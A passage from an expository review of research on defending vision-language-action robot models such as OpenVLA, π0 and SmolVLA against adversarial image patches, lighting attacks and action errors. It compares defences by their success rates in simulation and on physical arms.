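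### Old patches and recomputed ones

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, measured how much recomputing the patch matters. It studied OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that uses a fixed camera and another on the arm's wrist. Attacking both cameras lowers success much more than attacking either one. On Goal, the undefended model succeeds in 88.8% of attempts with a patch in the fixed camera's view, 61.4% with one in the wrist camera's view, and 22.2% with patches in both views.

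The next table gives results for patches in both views. The team computed the old patches against the undefended model and the new ones against the model under test.

| Suite | Encoder | Clean | Old patches | New patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| | Xu and colleagues' method | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| | Transferred defence | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 |
| Long | Original | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
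| | Xu and colleagues' method | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |
| | Transferred defence | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |

On Long, the success rate of the model defended with Xu and colleagues' method falls by 7 points under the old patches and by 49 under the new ones. The defence is still worthwhile, because the undefended model succeeds in only 10% of attempts and fine-tuning lowers clean success by less than a point.

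The figures for this defence also vary between papers. For the original OpenVLA on Goal, Zhang, Yang and colleagues report 60.4% success under EDPA after fine-tuning, while Xu and colleagues report 26.1%. Both groups report 77.2% clean success, so the gap may come from a difference in the patches.

The "transferred defence" in the table protects a model without adversarial training on its own task. OpenVLA-OFT has a separate version for each suite, and fine-tuning each one takes another 50,000 steps. The team recorded how adversarial fine-tuning changed the encoder's parameters on Spatial and on Object, then added the average of the two changes to the encoders for Goal and Long. The two changes are nearly perpendicular, so their average is about a quarter shorter than a typical single change. Adding the unscaled average gave 76.6% success on Goal under the old patches. Scaling it up by 1.35,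 to the typical length of a single change, raised success to 95.4%. Doubling the average instead lowered success to 74.2% under attack, and from 97.2% to 86.4% without an attack.

On OpenVLA, a defence learned from EDPA patches still gives little protection against AGSD after it is transferred to Goal. Task success under AGSD is only 2.0%, compared with 71.8% for a transferred SARF defence.

### Printed patches and a physical arm

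Both teams also tested printed patches on a PiPER, a tabletop robot arm, with 100 attempts per task and condition. The table gives average success rates.

| Printed patch | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Xu and colleagues' method, attacked | Newer defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSD, three tasks | 72.0 | 23.0 | 40.7 | 65.0 (SARF) |
| EDPA, four tasks | 68.0 | 20.3 | 48.5 | 45.8 (transferred) |

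The defences work on real hardware, but neither paper reports how often the defended arms succeed without a patch. The loss of clean performance, which was the main objection to adversarial training on the person-following robot, is therefore unknown for these arms. In the physical test of SARF, the undefended and defended models faced the same AGSD patch, which made the test easier than the simulated one.

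*CertVLA* (2026) certifies the arm's success by masking parts of the image rather than using adversarial training. OpenVLA-OFT reached 94% certified success in simulation, but certified success was 30% in a physical test.

### Training on the worst recorded action

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tuned the model against errors in its movements as well as its inputs. They worked mainly with π0, a VLA that starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step until they form an action. During training, the network learns the direction of these shifts from the recorded actions. The defence adds a second loss to the ordinary one:

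L(A) + max over δ of L(A + δ)

Here A is the recorded action and δ is an error of at most 0.03, about 1.5% of the range of movement. PGD searches for the δ that the network fits worst.

The algorithm alters the image or rewords the instruction, and trains the network to produce the recorded action despite the changed input. At each step it picks one kind of alteration, favouring those that raise the loss most and those it has rarely used. It also adds PGD noise of up to 8/255 to the images.

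The test used 17 disturbances on LIBERO, including dead pixels, a constant error in the movements and reworded instructions. Most were random and none adapted to the defended model, so the results show robustness to faults more than to attackers. The table averages the success rates for each group. The "random choice" version trains on randomly selected input disturbances.

| Disturbance | π0 | Random choice | RobustVLA |
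|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Movements (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 44.3 | 53.3 |
| Camera images (6) | 62.6 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8 | 67.2 | 76.9 |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

The gain in robustness is largest for camera images and much smaller for movements. This is probably because altering a recorded action does not add data on where the arm would have ended up, so the network is never trained to recover from that position.

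Guo and colleagues also tested a physical arm, the Fairino FR5, and this time reported clean success, which was 100% for every method. On one task with 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of disturbed attempts and RobustVLA in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, π0 reached 65.0% and RobustVLA 95.0%, so more ordinary data can provide some, but not all, of the robustness.

### A loss that LIBERO does not measure

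The small losses in clean performance on LIBERO may be misleading, because the benchmark covers a narrow range of conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success drops sharply when the camera or the arm starts in a different position. The tasks also seldom require the arm to tell objects apart by colour alone.

Watanabe and colleagues tested SmolVLA under a spotlight whose colour, brightness, height and beam width they had optimised to make the arm fail. Their defence has a min-max objective, but searching for the worst lighting at every training step would take too long, so they changed the images randomly instead. One version changed every aspect of colour, including hue. Another changed saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, but not hue. The physical task was to pick up a red or a blue ball, as instructed, with 80 attempts per condition.

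| Training | LIBERO-Spatial, clean / attacked | LIBERO-Spatial, greyscale images | Physical colour task, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 / 21.3 |
| All colour changes | 79.4 / 78.8 | 80.1 | 48.8 / 37.5 |
| Hue unchanged | – | – | 95.0 / 88.8 |

A network trained with all colour changes appears to lose less than two points on LIBERO-Spatial. It does equally well on greyscale images, so it has stopped using colour. On the physical task it loses 30 points without an attack, and 90% of its failures come from grasping the wrong ball. Like the one-parameter controller that reduces its gain, it resists the attack by relying less on what the attacker can change.

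The loss comes from the choice of perturbations. A large enough change of hue makes a red ball look blue, so the network can no longer tell which ball to grasp. If hue is left unchanged, none of the training perturbations alters the correct action. Li and colleagues, in their work on Atari games, proved that robustness need not lower clean performance under a similar condition. Training without hue changes raised SmolVLA's clean success on the colour task above that of ordinary training. The larger model π0.5 gained less, with its success rate rising from 47.5% to 51.3% without an attack and from 18.8% to 55.0% under one. It often grasped the wrong ball even after ordinary training, which Watanabe and colleagues attribute to its pre-training.
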